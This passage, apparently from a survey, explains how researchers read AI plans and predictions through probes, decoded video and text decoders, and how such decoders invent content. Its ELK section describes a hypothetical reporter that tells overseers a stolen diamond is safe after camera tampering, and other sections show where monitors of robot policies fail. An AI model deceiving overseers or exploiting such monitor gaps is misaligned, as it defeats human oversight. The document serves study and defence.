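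The difficulty came from labelling the squares as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that the network predicts moves for both players in turn. It stores each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player who moves next, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. With these labels, linear probes could read the board, and edits along the probes' directions changed which moves the network treated as legal.

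Unlike the Othello board, which shows the present position, the Sokoban arrows show moves the agent has planned but not yet made. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for future moves inside Leela, a strong open chess network. The researchers chose tactical puzzles with one best line of play and used activation patching to change the network's internal representation of single squares. Changes to the squares where later moves in the line would land had unusually large effects on Leela's choice of its next move. This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in such positions. But the researchers followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives, and they didn't work out how it looks ahead.

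Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one possible sequence of moves. How it does so depends heavily on the position. Chess still has no equivalent of the Sokoban map that can show a whole plan for every position.

Even a perfect map might not predict Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works and is then overruled. According to its subtitle, "learned priors override look-ahead". A decoder that correctly displayed the winning line in such a puzzle would mislead anyone who expected Leela to play it.

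### What makes the arrows readable

The Sokoban researchers knew what to look for because the rules of the game suggest that a plan will involve where the agent walks and where the boxes go, with only five possible labels for each square. Even in such a simple game, a reasonable guess can be wrong, as the failed search for a list of moves shows, and so can the choice of labels, as in Othello. A probe finds only what someone has thought to label, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose language model might represent when working on a diagnosis or a business decision.

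The network's design also keeps the memory of each square in a matching place on a grid, so an arrow has an obvious position on the map. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, though, many channels are shifted by a square or two, and the researchers had to correct the shift before drawing the channels. Bush and colleagues found similar maps in a network without recurrence, where the plan develops from layer to layer, but that network uses the same kind of grid. They don't expect the approach to carry over directly to networks without a grid, such as those that control simulated robots. In a language model, positions correspond to tokens in a text, and a plan for a journey or an argument has no natural position among the tokens.

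The correct labels came from the agent's own behaviour, since each planned step could be checked against what the agent went on to do. This works for some plans in language models, such as a rhyme that the model later writes, but not for a consideration that the model weighs and rejects, or for a motive that never shows up in its answers.

Interventions carry over better to language models. Researchers have replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, and the model then named California's capital. They could predict that answer, just as they could predict a particular push from an arrow on a Sokoban square. But if a researcher strengthens a direction labelled "suspicion", many different changes in the model's answers could seem to confirm the label.

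## Turning a world model's predictions into video

A plan in Sokoban can be drawn on the squares of the board, but a household robot or an agent in a three-dimensional game works from camera images. Many such systems use a world model to predict how a scene will change, and an agent can use these predictions to try out actions before choosing one. The predictions are often compressed vectors rather than pixels, and the natural way to make them readable is to decode them into video.

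### A decoder built in from the start

The Dreamer agents learn with an image decoder. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which plays the video game Minecraft. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses each frame of recorded play into vectors, and a decoder learns to rebuild the frame from them. The loss combines squared pixel error with a measure of visual similarity.
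2. With the encoder fixed, a dynamics model learns to predict the next frame's vectors from earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
3. The agent practises inside this model. It picks an action, the model predicts the next vectors, and training favours actions that lead to high predicted rewards.
4. The decoder turns the predicted vectors into frames that people can watch.

The agent learns from the vectors, so it doesn't need the fourth step. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recordings of the game, and it did so in 0.7% of hour-long episodes.

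In a more direct test of the decoded video, a human player tried to carry out 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the model generated each frame in response to the controls. The player completed 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built.

Dreamer 4 still makes visible mistakes, such as sometimes changing items in the player's inventory for no reason. The loss averages over the whole frame, so a small icon contributes little to it even if the icon is important in the game. Each video is also only one sample, because the dynamics model builds every frame from random noise and a second run could show a different future.

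### A decoder added afterwards

Meta's V-JEPA models never learn to produce images. For *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video. They hid parts of each clip, and a predictor had to estimate the encoder's vectors for the hidden parts. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass. A second predictor then learned how a robot arm's movements change the vectors, using less than 62 hours of robot video.

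To choose a movement, the system compares the predicted vectors with those of a picture of the goal:

distance = Σ |predicted vectors after the movement − vectors of the goal picture|

The planner samples 800 movements, concentrates the next sample around the ten best, and repeats this for ten rounds before moving the arm and planning again. In simple reaching tests, it brought the arm to within 4 cm of the target without generating an image.

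To see what the model predicts, Assran and colleagues trained a separate decoder while keeping the encoder fixed. The decoder learned to rebuild real frames from the encoder's vectors, and they then gave it the predictor's vectors. They compared the real frames, the frames rebuilt from the encoder's vectors, and the frames decoded from the prediction. The frames rebuilt from the encoder's vectors already had blurry backgrounds, so the predictor can't be the only cause of the blur. However, the cup ended up slightly too low in the predicted frames, which the researchers attribute to prediction errors that build up over time.

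They also predicted the outcome of the same arm movements with the gripper closed and with it open. The cup moved only when the gripper was closed. The decoder never received the gripper command, so the difference most likely came from the prediction.

A decoder trained after the predictor can add details that weren't in the predictor's output. Suppose the predicted vectors don't record whether a pixel is black (0) or white (1), and both are equally common. A decoder trained on squared error does best by drawing grey, because 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 every time, while guessing black or white gives an average error of 0.5. Missing information therefore tends to show up as blur. A diffusion decoder, which turns random noise into a sharp image, would draw black in some samples and white in others. Its pictures look better, but a viewer who sees only one can't tell which details the decoder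 filled in.

*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the first V-JEPA, separates what the prediction contains from what the decoder adds by decoding the same prediction several times. The decoder receives only the predicted vectors for the hidden region, not the visible surroundings. The objects and their positions varied across samples while the motion stayed consistent, and the researchers attribute to the prediction only what the samples share. This excludes details the decoder adds at random, but it can miss details the decoder adds every time. If nearly every robot in the decoder's training videos had a black gripper, every sample might show a black gripper, whatever the prediction contained.

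Dreamer 4's decoder also has this problem to some degree, because it was trained to restore frames with up to 90% of their patches hidden. But unlike V-JEPA's vectors, Dreamer 4's had to hold enough information to rebuild an image.

### Robots that predict video and actions together

A world action model predicts both a short video of the future and the robot's next movements. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) traces the idea to systems such as GR-1 and GR-2, which predate the term. In principle, an operator can watch the predicted video and stop the robot before it moves.

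Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built a world action model called DreamZero at NVIDIA. They trained a 14-billion-parameter video generator to turn noise into video and actions at the same time. After each short run of actions, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, which stops errors from accumulating. DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, too many for a person to approve one by one, so a human check would require a slower robot or an automatic filter.

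Ye and colleagues describe the video as an implicit plan that guides the actions:

*p*(video, actions) = *p*(video) × *p*(actions | video)

They report that the predicted actions closely match the generated video, and give examples from tasks the model had not seen in training. The formula can't establish that the model computes the video first, because any joint probability can also be split in the opposite order.

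### What the robot expects

The video is most useful for checking what a policy (the part of a system that chooses actions) expects to happen, because researchers can carry out the actions and compare the results. *Cosmos 3* (2026) does this in a simulator. Its predicted video from a side camera scored 23.19 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared pixel error)

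That is a typical error of about 7% of the full brightness range. But the score can overstate a model's accuracy, because most of the picture is a table and a wall that don't move. *GreenWAM* (2026) therefore compares its model with a baseline that repeats the last real frame. In successful runs in familiar scenes, the model's predictions beat the baseline by a median of 9.6 decibels, meaning their squared error was about nine times smaller.

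*GreenWAM* also examined 20 randomly chosen failures in familiar scenes. In 19 of them, the video correctly showed the failure, such as a block that the gripper never released or blocks stacked in the wrong order. An operator who knew the task could have foreseen these failures from the video.

The video was less reliable when the researchers changed the background, lighting, clutter and table height. They traced 13 of 20 failures in these conditions to the policy's perception of the scene. In some, the prediction didn't match what happened, while in others the policy picked up the wrong object, as it had predicted. Across all runs in changed scenes, the success rate was 85% when the predictions were most accurate and 27% when they were least accurate. The link also held when the researchers judged the predictions by only the first 100 steps, which reduces the concern that failed movements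 made the later predictions less accurate.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured the same kind of agreement in two other models. They compared the predicted future with the real one in compressed vectors and turned the distance *d* into a score:

consistency = exp(−0.1 × *d*)

After adjusting for differences between tasks, successful runs scored higher than failed ones by 0.76 standard deviations in one model and 0.99 in the other. A simple classifier used the score to separate successes from failures, with an AUC of 0.77 for the first model and 0.88 for the second. AUC is the chance that a random success ranks above a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUCs overstate how well the score separates them, because the researchers calculated them only on tasks where successes had the higher average score.

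On the remaining tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs could score higher than successful ones because the robot got stuck and the model correctly predicted that almost nothing would change. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. An automatic monitor that checked only for mismatches would miss a robot that had stopped making progress.

The score also can't be computed until the robot has executed the actions. To check proposed actions beforehand, *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates a robot's movements from video. It compares the movements estimated from the predicted video with the actions the policy proposes. Agreement shows that the video and the actions describe the same movement, but the paper notes that both can still be wrong about the world. The inverse dynamics model can also introduce errors. *Turning Video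 Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) finds that some of these models follow the video less faithfully when training data are scarce or the robot has many joints to control.

Some predicted videos show movements that no robot could make. *EVA* (2026) addresses this by penalising videos whose implied motion is jerky or exceeds the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. Other videos are too optimistic. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) cites a benchmark, MiraBench, in which plausible-looking predictions did not reflect disturbances that should have caused a failure. A reassuring video is therefore weaker evidence than one that shows something going wrong. To guard against this optimism, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's predictions on ordinary play rather than on clips selected for success.

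### Why it acts

A policy may predict the future accurately without using that prediction to choose its action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a suitable standard for written reasoning in policies. If a step is changed from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the action must change to match. The equivalent test for video would replace a predicted future in which the gripper reaches for the red block with one in which it reaches for the blue block, then check which block the arm reaches for.

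Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, came close to this test. They trained policies in which the actions can draw on the predicted video, then altered the video's vectors while the policy was choosing its actions. One change mixed the vectors with up to 50% noise. The other swapped the order of the two predicted time steps. The familiar tasks came from a benchmark called RoboCasa-GR1. The unfamiliar ones, from LIBERO-Plus, included new camera angles, lighting and layouts. These are the results for the strongest version of each change:

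| Result | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in actions, noise added | under 1% | under 1% |
| Change in actions, order reversed | 2.3–2.4% | 12.8–14.4% |
| Loss of success, noise added | little or none | little or none |
| Loss of success, order reversed | 6–11 points | 24–32 points |

The predicted future affects the actions mainly through its order in time. This is a problem for using the video as an explanation, because viewers naturally look at its content, such as which object the hand approaches. Replacing the latent visual tokens in Mirage with noise had similarly little effect on its answers. Tang and colleagues' test isn't conclusive, since a mixture with 50% noise may keep a rough outline of the scene, and a reversed future may disrupt a policy simply because it is strange. They also used moderate-sized models, and larger ones may behave differently.

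Other studies disagree about whether a robot needs to generate the video. *Fast-WAM* (2026) trains a policy to predict video but skips that step when the robot acts. The policy did about as well as versions that generated the video first, while leaving video out of training hurt it much more. But *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports a gain of 7.8% on kitchen tasks from predicting images at run time. Tang and colleagues' comparisons may partly reconcile the two results. Access to the predicted future raised success by about 15 points in unfamiliar conditions but lowered it by 2 to 4 points on familiar tasks. *Utility-WAM* (2026) also finds that predicted futures sometimes make actions worse, and its system skips up to 75.5% of them. If an operator turned the video back on in a policy like Fast-WAM's, the video would show a forecast that the policy didn't use to choose its actions.

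Some systems are designed to let the actions differ from the video. The action model in *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026) treats the video as an example to learn from and uses real camera frames to correct the video's spatial errors. The policy in *mimic-video* (2025) performs best when the video is still partly noise, so it acts on a less definite prediction than the finished video an operator would want to see. Design choices that improve control can therefore make the video less accurate as a guide to the action.

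### What it wants

Even a video that did control the action wouldn't show which part of the predicted outcome was the aim. If the video shows a robot knocking over a glass as it reaches for a plate, it would look the same whether knocking over the glass was a side effect or the purpose. A correct forecast also doesn't explain why the *GreenWAM* policy stacked its blocks in the wrong order. The policy may have misinterpreted the instruction or repeated an order that was common in its training.

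In the two world models, the goal is largely separate from the video. V-JEPA 2's robot works towards a picture that a person supplies. Hafner and colleagues deliberately kept task information from feeding directly into Dreamer 4's predictions, so the task affects the imagined future only through the agent's actions. The agent's predicted rewards are better evidence than the video of what it has learned to pursue. World action models receive the instruction before they generate the video, so the video could reflect the task, but a video that matches the instruction doesn't rule out another aim that requires the same movements.

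To tell a robot's aims from side effects, researchers have to change the situation. Suppose they move the glass out of the way. If the robot still goes straight for the plate, hitting the glass was probably a side effect, but if the arm detours to hit it, that was probably part of the aim. Predicted video could make such trials cheaper and safer, because nobody would have to break a real glass, but the evidence would come from comparing the robot's choices across many scenes. The videos would also have to be long enough for the aim to matter, so a few seconds wouldn't be enough for an aim that takes an hour to achieve.

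## Testing whether a decoder reports or invents

Decoders often fill gaps in an activation with whatever their training makes likely (the decoder prior). These additions look just like the parts that come from the activation, so readers can't identify them from the output alone. The clearest evidence of this comes from brain decoding, where researchers know which picture a person was looking at and can compare it with the decoded image.

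### How a prior becomes an answer

Bayes' rule shows how the prior enters the output:

*p*(content | activation) ∝ *p*(activation | content) × *p*(content)

The last term, the prior, reflects how common each kind of content was in the decoder's training. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable this activation would be if that content were present. Training a decoder to give the right answer a high probability pushes its output towards the product of these two terms, even if it never computes them separately.

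Suppose a decoder learned from brain scans of people looking at pictures, of which 60% showed giraffes, 30% aeroplanes and 10% clocks. It then receives two new activations, A and B.

| Content | Prior | Likelihood of A | Answer for A | Likelihood of B | Answer for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 60% | 0.1 | 33% | 0.2 | 60% |
| Aeroplane | 30% | 0.1 | 17% | 0.2 | 30% |
| Clock | 10% | 0.9 | 50% | 0.2 | 10% |

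For the clock and activation A, the product is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is half the column total of 0.18. Activation B is equally likely whatever the person saw, so it carries no information and the answer is the prior.

"Giraffe" is a sensible guess for B, and on pictures with the same mix it would be right 60% of the time. But if an image generator turns that guess into a detailed picture of one particular giraffe, a viewer can't tell that the scan contributed nothing. A decoder can also understate unusual content, which is often what an auditor most wants to find. Activation A is nine times as likely with a clock as with anything else, yet the decoder gives the clock a probability of only 50%, because clocks were rare in training.

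### Convincing pictures from scrambled scans

Many brain decoders use functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A translator, often a linear regression, converts the voxel values into the features an image model uses, and a generator turns those features into a picture. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two systems known for realistic images, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both decode features of a text description from the scan and use them to guide a diffusion model. The researchers compared them with an older method, iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features in an image-recognition network match those decoded from the scan.

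Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and meaning of the test pictures in the Natural Scene Dataset, which the developers of both newer systems had used. The researchers then switched to Deeprecon, a dataset that includes simple artificial shapes and test photographs from categories absent from the training set. The two newer systems still produced realistic images, but these resembled the originals much less. The systems even turned plain geometric shapes into realistic pictures of something else. The older method gave faithful results on both datasets.

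That comparison has weaknesses. It used one person from each dataset, Deeprecon has about 8,000 scans per person while the other dataset has 30,000, and both Deeprecon and iCNN come from the same research group. A second test avoided the difference in size. Shirakawa and colleagues sorted the Natural Scene Dataset into 40 clusters, such as skiing or giraffes, and removed one cluster at a time from the training data. A control training set of equal size kept examples of that cluster. When the cluster was removed, the translator often matched none of its scans to the right cluster, like a classifier that can choose only among categories it has seen.

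In one test, the researchers shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, which destroyed any link between a scan and its picture. They then followed the selection procedure published for StableDiffusionReconstruction, generating five images and keeping the one most similar to the true picture. Some of the results still looked convincing, because the selection step compared each candidate with the true picture.

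Five attempts can be enough because the system's range is so narrow. A linear translator's prediction is always a weighted sum of the features it saw in training:

predicted features = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ

Each *y* is the feature vector of a training picture, and the weights *m* depend on the scan. If the training pictures fall into a few tight clusters, the predictions stay close to those clusters whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In simulations, more varied training clusters fixed the problem even when the total amount of data stayed the same. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in line with the number of feature dimensions, so training doesn't have to cover every possible combination of features.

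A common way of scoring reconstructions can hide the collapse. In pairwise identification, the decoded result must be closer to the true picture than to one other test picture. Suppose the test set has *k* equally common categories, and the decoder does no better than chance within a category but is right with probability *q* between categories. Then

accuracy = (1/*k*) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*) × *q*

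With *q* = 1, accuracy is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, although the decoder has no information about the individual picture. A harder test compared the features Brain-Diffuser decoded with the true picture and 8,859 training pictures, and the true picture was almost never the closest.

Shirakawa and colleagues also gave each generator the true features of the target picture instead of features decoded from brain scans. The newer systems returned images with the right subject but a different appearance, so even a perfect translation of the scan wouldn't have recovered what the person saw. They conclude that the realistic pictures are largely a mixture of classification and hallucination, since the scans contain information about the category and the generator supplies much of the rest.

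Two of the same researchers later worked out how much evidence a convincing output provides. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use the ratio

*p*(looks convincing | correct) / *p*(looks convincing | incorrect)

When realistic images were hard to make, convincing wrong outputs were rare. In an example from Kamitani and Shirakawa, a correct output looks convincing 90% of the time, and a generator with about 50 effectively different outputs produces a convincing wrong one 1/50 = 2% of the time. The ratio is 45. If a researcher makes 20 independent attempts and shows the best, the chance of a convincing wrong output rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% and the ratio falls to 2.7. Sharper images don't help, because processing a scan after recording it can't add information about what the person saw. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend widening the range of outputs a system can actually produce,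 and measuring how often convincing outputs appear when the target is absent.

### Imagined scenes and silent speech

Nobody else can see what a person imagines, so decoding imagined pictures is closer to decoding a model's hidden reasoning than decoding seen pictures is. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) reviews this work. Developers usually train the decoders on pictures people saw and score them against a stand-in for the imagined one, such as a picture the person memorised beforehand. In published tests where human judges chose between two options, so that guessing would give 50%, the MindEye2 decoder's accuracy fell from 83% on seen pictures to 57% on imagined ones. Another decoder, MIRAGE, started at almost the same level and fell only to 78%. These figures come from separate reports, but they suggest that success on cases with known answers is a poor guide to success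 on hidden ones.

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded into text. Six people watched short videos in a scanner and also recalled them from memory. Linear decoders translated the scans into the features that a language model computes from a caption. The description then grew by trial and error:

1. The search starts from a placeholder with no meaning.
2. It blanks out words or inserts gaps, and a second language model suggests words to fill them.
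3. It keeps the candidates whose features best match those decoded from the brain.
4. It repeats this 100 times.

The finished descriptions identified the right video among 100 about half the time when people were watching it and nearly 40% of the time when the most proficient participants were recalling it, compared with 1% by chance.

The second language model tends to produce fluent sentences, so it might have invented the relations between the people and objects in a scene. Horikawa tested this in two ways. Shuffling the words of a finished description made it match the brain-decoded features less well. When the decoders were trained on captions with scrambled word order, the same search produced incoherent strings of words, so the second language model couldn't make the text coherent by itself.

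The second result also shows how much the training captions shape the output. Horikawa therefore calls the method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction of mental content. The videos mostly showed ordinary scenes, so it is unclear whether the method would correctly describe a man biting a dog or would instead describe the more familiar event, a dog biting a man.

Inner speech allows a more direct test of the prior. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with severely impaired speech. Three of them silently spoke sentences they had been given, and the system got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 26% to 54% wrong for the two people who tried it. A language model helps the system choose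 likely word sequences, so some of the accuracy comes from knowledge of English.

Kunz and colleagues removed that help in a test where two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words. The decoder could output only numbers, and it chose each one without regard to its neighbours, so decoding "two" did not make "three" more likely to come next. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during a trial, but not when the researchers ran the same analysis on recordings of silently spoken sentences. Because a number-only decoder outputs numbers whatever the input, they also ran the ordinary large-vocabulary system, which produced more numbers during counting than during the sentences. Together, these results are good evidence that the decoder had picked up silent counting.

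Freer thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite food or film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues didn't publish these because they couldn't tell whether the phrases matched what the participants were thinking. A stronger language model might have made the output readable without making it more accurate.

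### What the prompt already gives away

A decoder for a language model can also score well by recovering the prompt from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* calls information privileged if researchers can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. It examines two decoders that write text, Pan and colleagues' LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes. Patchscopes needs no extra training. It inserts an activation into a language model's processing and has the model complete a prompt such as "The name of the city is".

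The answer to each benchmark question was a fact about something in the input text, such as the currency of the United States. As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
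| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Neither decoder beat the baseline on average. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and used the reconstructed text to answer the questions. This method did about as well as the LatentQA decoder on most kinds of fact. The decoder could therefore have reached its score by recovering the prompt and answering from general knowledge, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

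A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the decoder hasn't. The researchers trained target models on three versions of a set of biographies of invented people. In the first, each person's country and tastes fitted the associations of their name. The second shuffled these attributes among the people, and the third used entirely made-up names and attributes. On Llama, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. When the decoders were given activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, their answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the model had learned, because the decoders were relying on their own associations with the names.

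The decoders may have failed partly because the facts were hard to read from those activations by any method. In a related test on invented people, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues later built activation oracles that did recover some facts about invented people.

In a final experiment, the researchers taught the decoder's base model about the invented people but not the target model. The target's activations therefore held no facts about these people for a decoder to report, yet the two methods gave the "right" answer 12% to 50% of the time. Guessing explains part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes was marked correct if any of several outputs was. The paper suggests a stricter benchmark of inputs on which the two models give different answers. Switching to the target's answer when given the target's activations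 would be much better evidence that a decoder had read them.

### The answer a person would believe

A decoder can make full use of an activation and still give the wrong account if its training rewards it for agreeing with people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some forecasts might look good only because the actions include tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the false picture.

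The researchers consider adding a "reporter", a decoder that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It learns from simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would fit those cases:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in the room, for example, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and names the place.
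- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person watching would conclude.

| Situation | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits in plain view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief carries it out on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it, and the altered camera still shows it | Safe | Gone | Safe |

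If training covers only the first two situations, both reporters get a perfect score, so the score can't show which one training has produced. If the third situation were added with a label from a person who has been fooled, the human simulator would fit the data better than the other reporter. Decoders already in use learn partly from labels of this kind. For example, the warm start for Anthropic's autoencoders used guesses about the target model's thinking that another model made from the text alone.

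One reply is to add more cameras and have people watch more closely. Christiano and colleagues support independent sensors but warn that this approach may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. Developers would also be adding sensors to guard against their own system. Christiano and colleagues examined several ways of collecting richer training data and found a counterexample to each.

Other replies keep the data but change what training favours. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. This is meant to penalise the human simulator, which uses only what a person could observe. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state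 without describing it.

None of the replies in these documents solves the problem. Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, says the organisers didn't know how to do direct translation. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page written a few years after the report, still says there is no surefire way to recover knowledge that a model has but its developers lack.

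The researchers set an unusually high standard by rejecting any method for which they can describe one plausible failure. Their argument shows that a decoder's accuracy on questions people can answer doesn't establish its accuracy on questions they can't. It doesn't show that today's decoders are human simulators.

### A sequence of tests

Suppose researchers train a language model on texts about a made-up country, where the town of Velm is in the province of Orrin, whose capital is Tarsk. When they ask for the capital of the province containing Velm, the model answers "Tarsk", and a decoder applied to a middle layer outputs "Orrin". Six tests can help establish whether the decoder found this intermediate step in the activation or made it up.

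| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or shuffled activations | The output depends on this activation | Whether the activation adds anything to the prompt |
| Input-only baseline | The decoder gives information that the baseline can't get from the prompt | Whether the model uses that information |
| Control task for probes | The probe's score isn't mainly rote learning | Whether the probe works out the fact itself, and whether the model uses it |
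| Unfamiliar content | The decoder can go beyond the content of its own training | Whether it copes with content that is stranger still |
| Causal intervention | The model's answer depends on what the decoder reads | Whether the decoder's words describe that role correctly |
| Agreement between independent decoders | The reading isn't a quirk of one decoder | Whether the decoders share a bias |

For the first test, researchers give the decoder a blank or an activation from another prompt and keep everything else the same. A blank shows the prior directly, but zeros can disrupt a network, so a real activation from elsewhere is usually the better choice. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure for brain decoders that works here too:

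dependence = (score with the right activation − score with another) / (score with the right activation − chance)

If the decoder picks the correct province from two options 80% of the time with the right activation and 65% with the wrong one, dependence is (80 − 65) / (80 − 50) = 0.5. Half of its success above chance comes from something other than the activation, such as the wording of the question. The wrong activation should come from a sentence about another town in the same country. If it came from a recipe instead, the decoder could pass just by recognising that the subject is geography. Any selection, such as keeping the best of five outputs, must follow the same rule with both activations. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet validated the measure on independent data. A human simulator would also pass this test easily, because its answers depend on the activation.

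An input-only baseline gives another model the same text and question. For the sentence about Dallas, that model would also output "Texas", so a decoder's answer of "Texas" may be right but isn't evidence that the decoder read the model. The town of Velm is a better test because a baseline that hasn't seen the invented texts could name its province only by chance. For the vault, the baseline should also receive the predicted video, since a human simulator relies on it.

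A probe trained to predict a town's province could recognise each town and memorise its province. Hewitt and Liang's random-label control exposes this if each town keeps the same random province wherever it appears. A probe that scores 95% on the real provinces and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, so memorisation could explain most of its success. A probe can pass this control and still compute part of the answer itself, by combining simpler information in the activation. To check for that, researchers can train the same probe on the raw input or on activations from a network with random weights. For decoders that write prose, a control similar to random labels would be to train them on activations paired with the wrong texts.

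Tests on unfamiliar content should leave out whole kinds of content, as Shirakawa and colleagues did with their clusters, because a decoder trained on giraffes is already familiar with what a new picture of a giraffe shows. Here, the decoder's training must not have included Orrin. Researchers could also plant facts that a reader of the prompt would get wrong, such as teaching the model that a town called East Orrin is in a different province from Orrin. A human simulator would infer the province from the town's name, while a direct translator would give the province the model had learned. This works only for facts that researchers have planted or can otherwise check. A failure is also hard to interpret, since the activation may not contain the fact in a form that any decoder could read.

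The strongest of these tests is causal intervention. If the decoder's reading is right, replacing the representation of Orrin with that of another province should make the model name the other capital, much as changing an arrow redirected the Sokoban agent. Random changes of the same size should not produce that answer. Even if the edit works, the direction labelled "Orrin" might merely promote the word "Tarsk". Asking for the province's largest river after the same edit would help rule that out. None of the brain studies described here includes a test like this. Their researchers knew what people had seen but couldn't replace a thought and observe the effect. Language model activations are easy to edit, but the right reading is often unknown.

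Agreement between decoders is the strongest evidence when they fail for different reasons. If each of two decoders outputs "Orrin" 90% of the time when the activation contains it and 10% of the time when it doesn't, one such reading multiplies the odds that it is there by 9, and two independent readings multiply them by 81. But if the second decoder always repeats the first one's mistakes, its agreement adds nothing. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point about collections of impressive outputs from a single model. Vocabulary projection and a trained autoencoder are a reasonable pair, since projection has no training of its own that could lead it to invent content. Disagreement can be useful too, as when iCNN produced a plain shape and the diffusion systems produced a realistic scene from the same scan. Two reporters trained on the same human judgements, however, could both report every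 time that a stolen diamond was safe.
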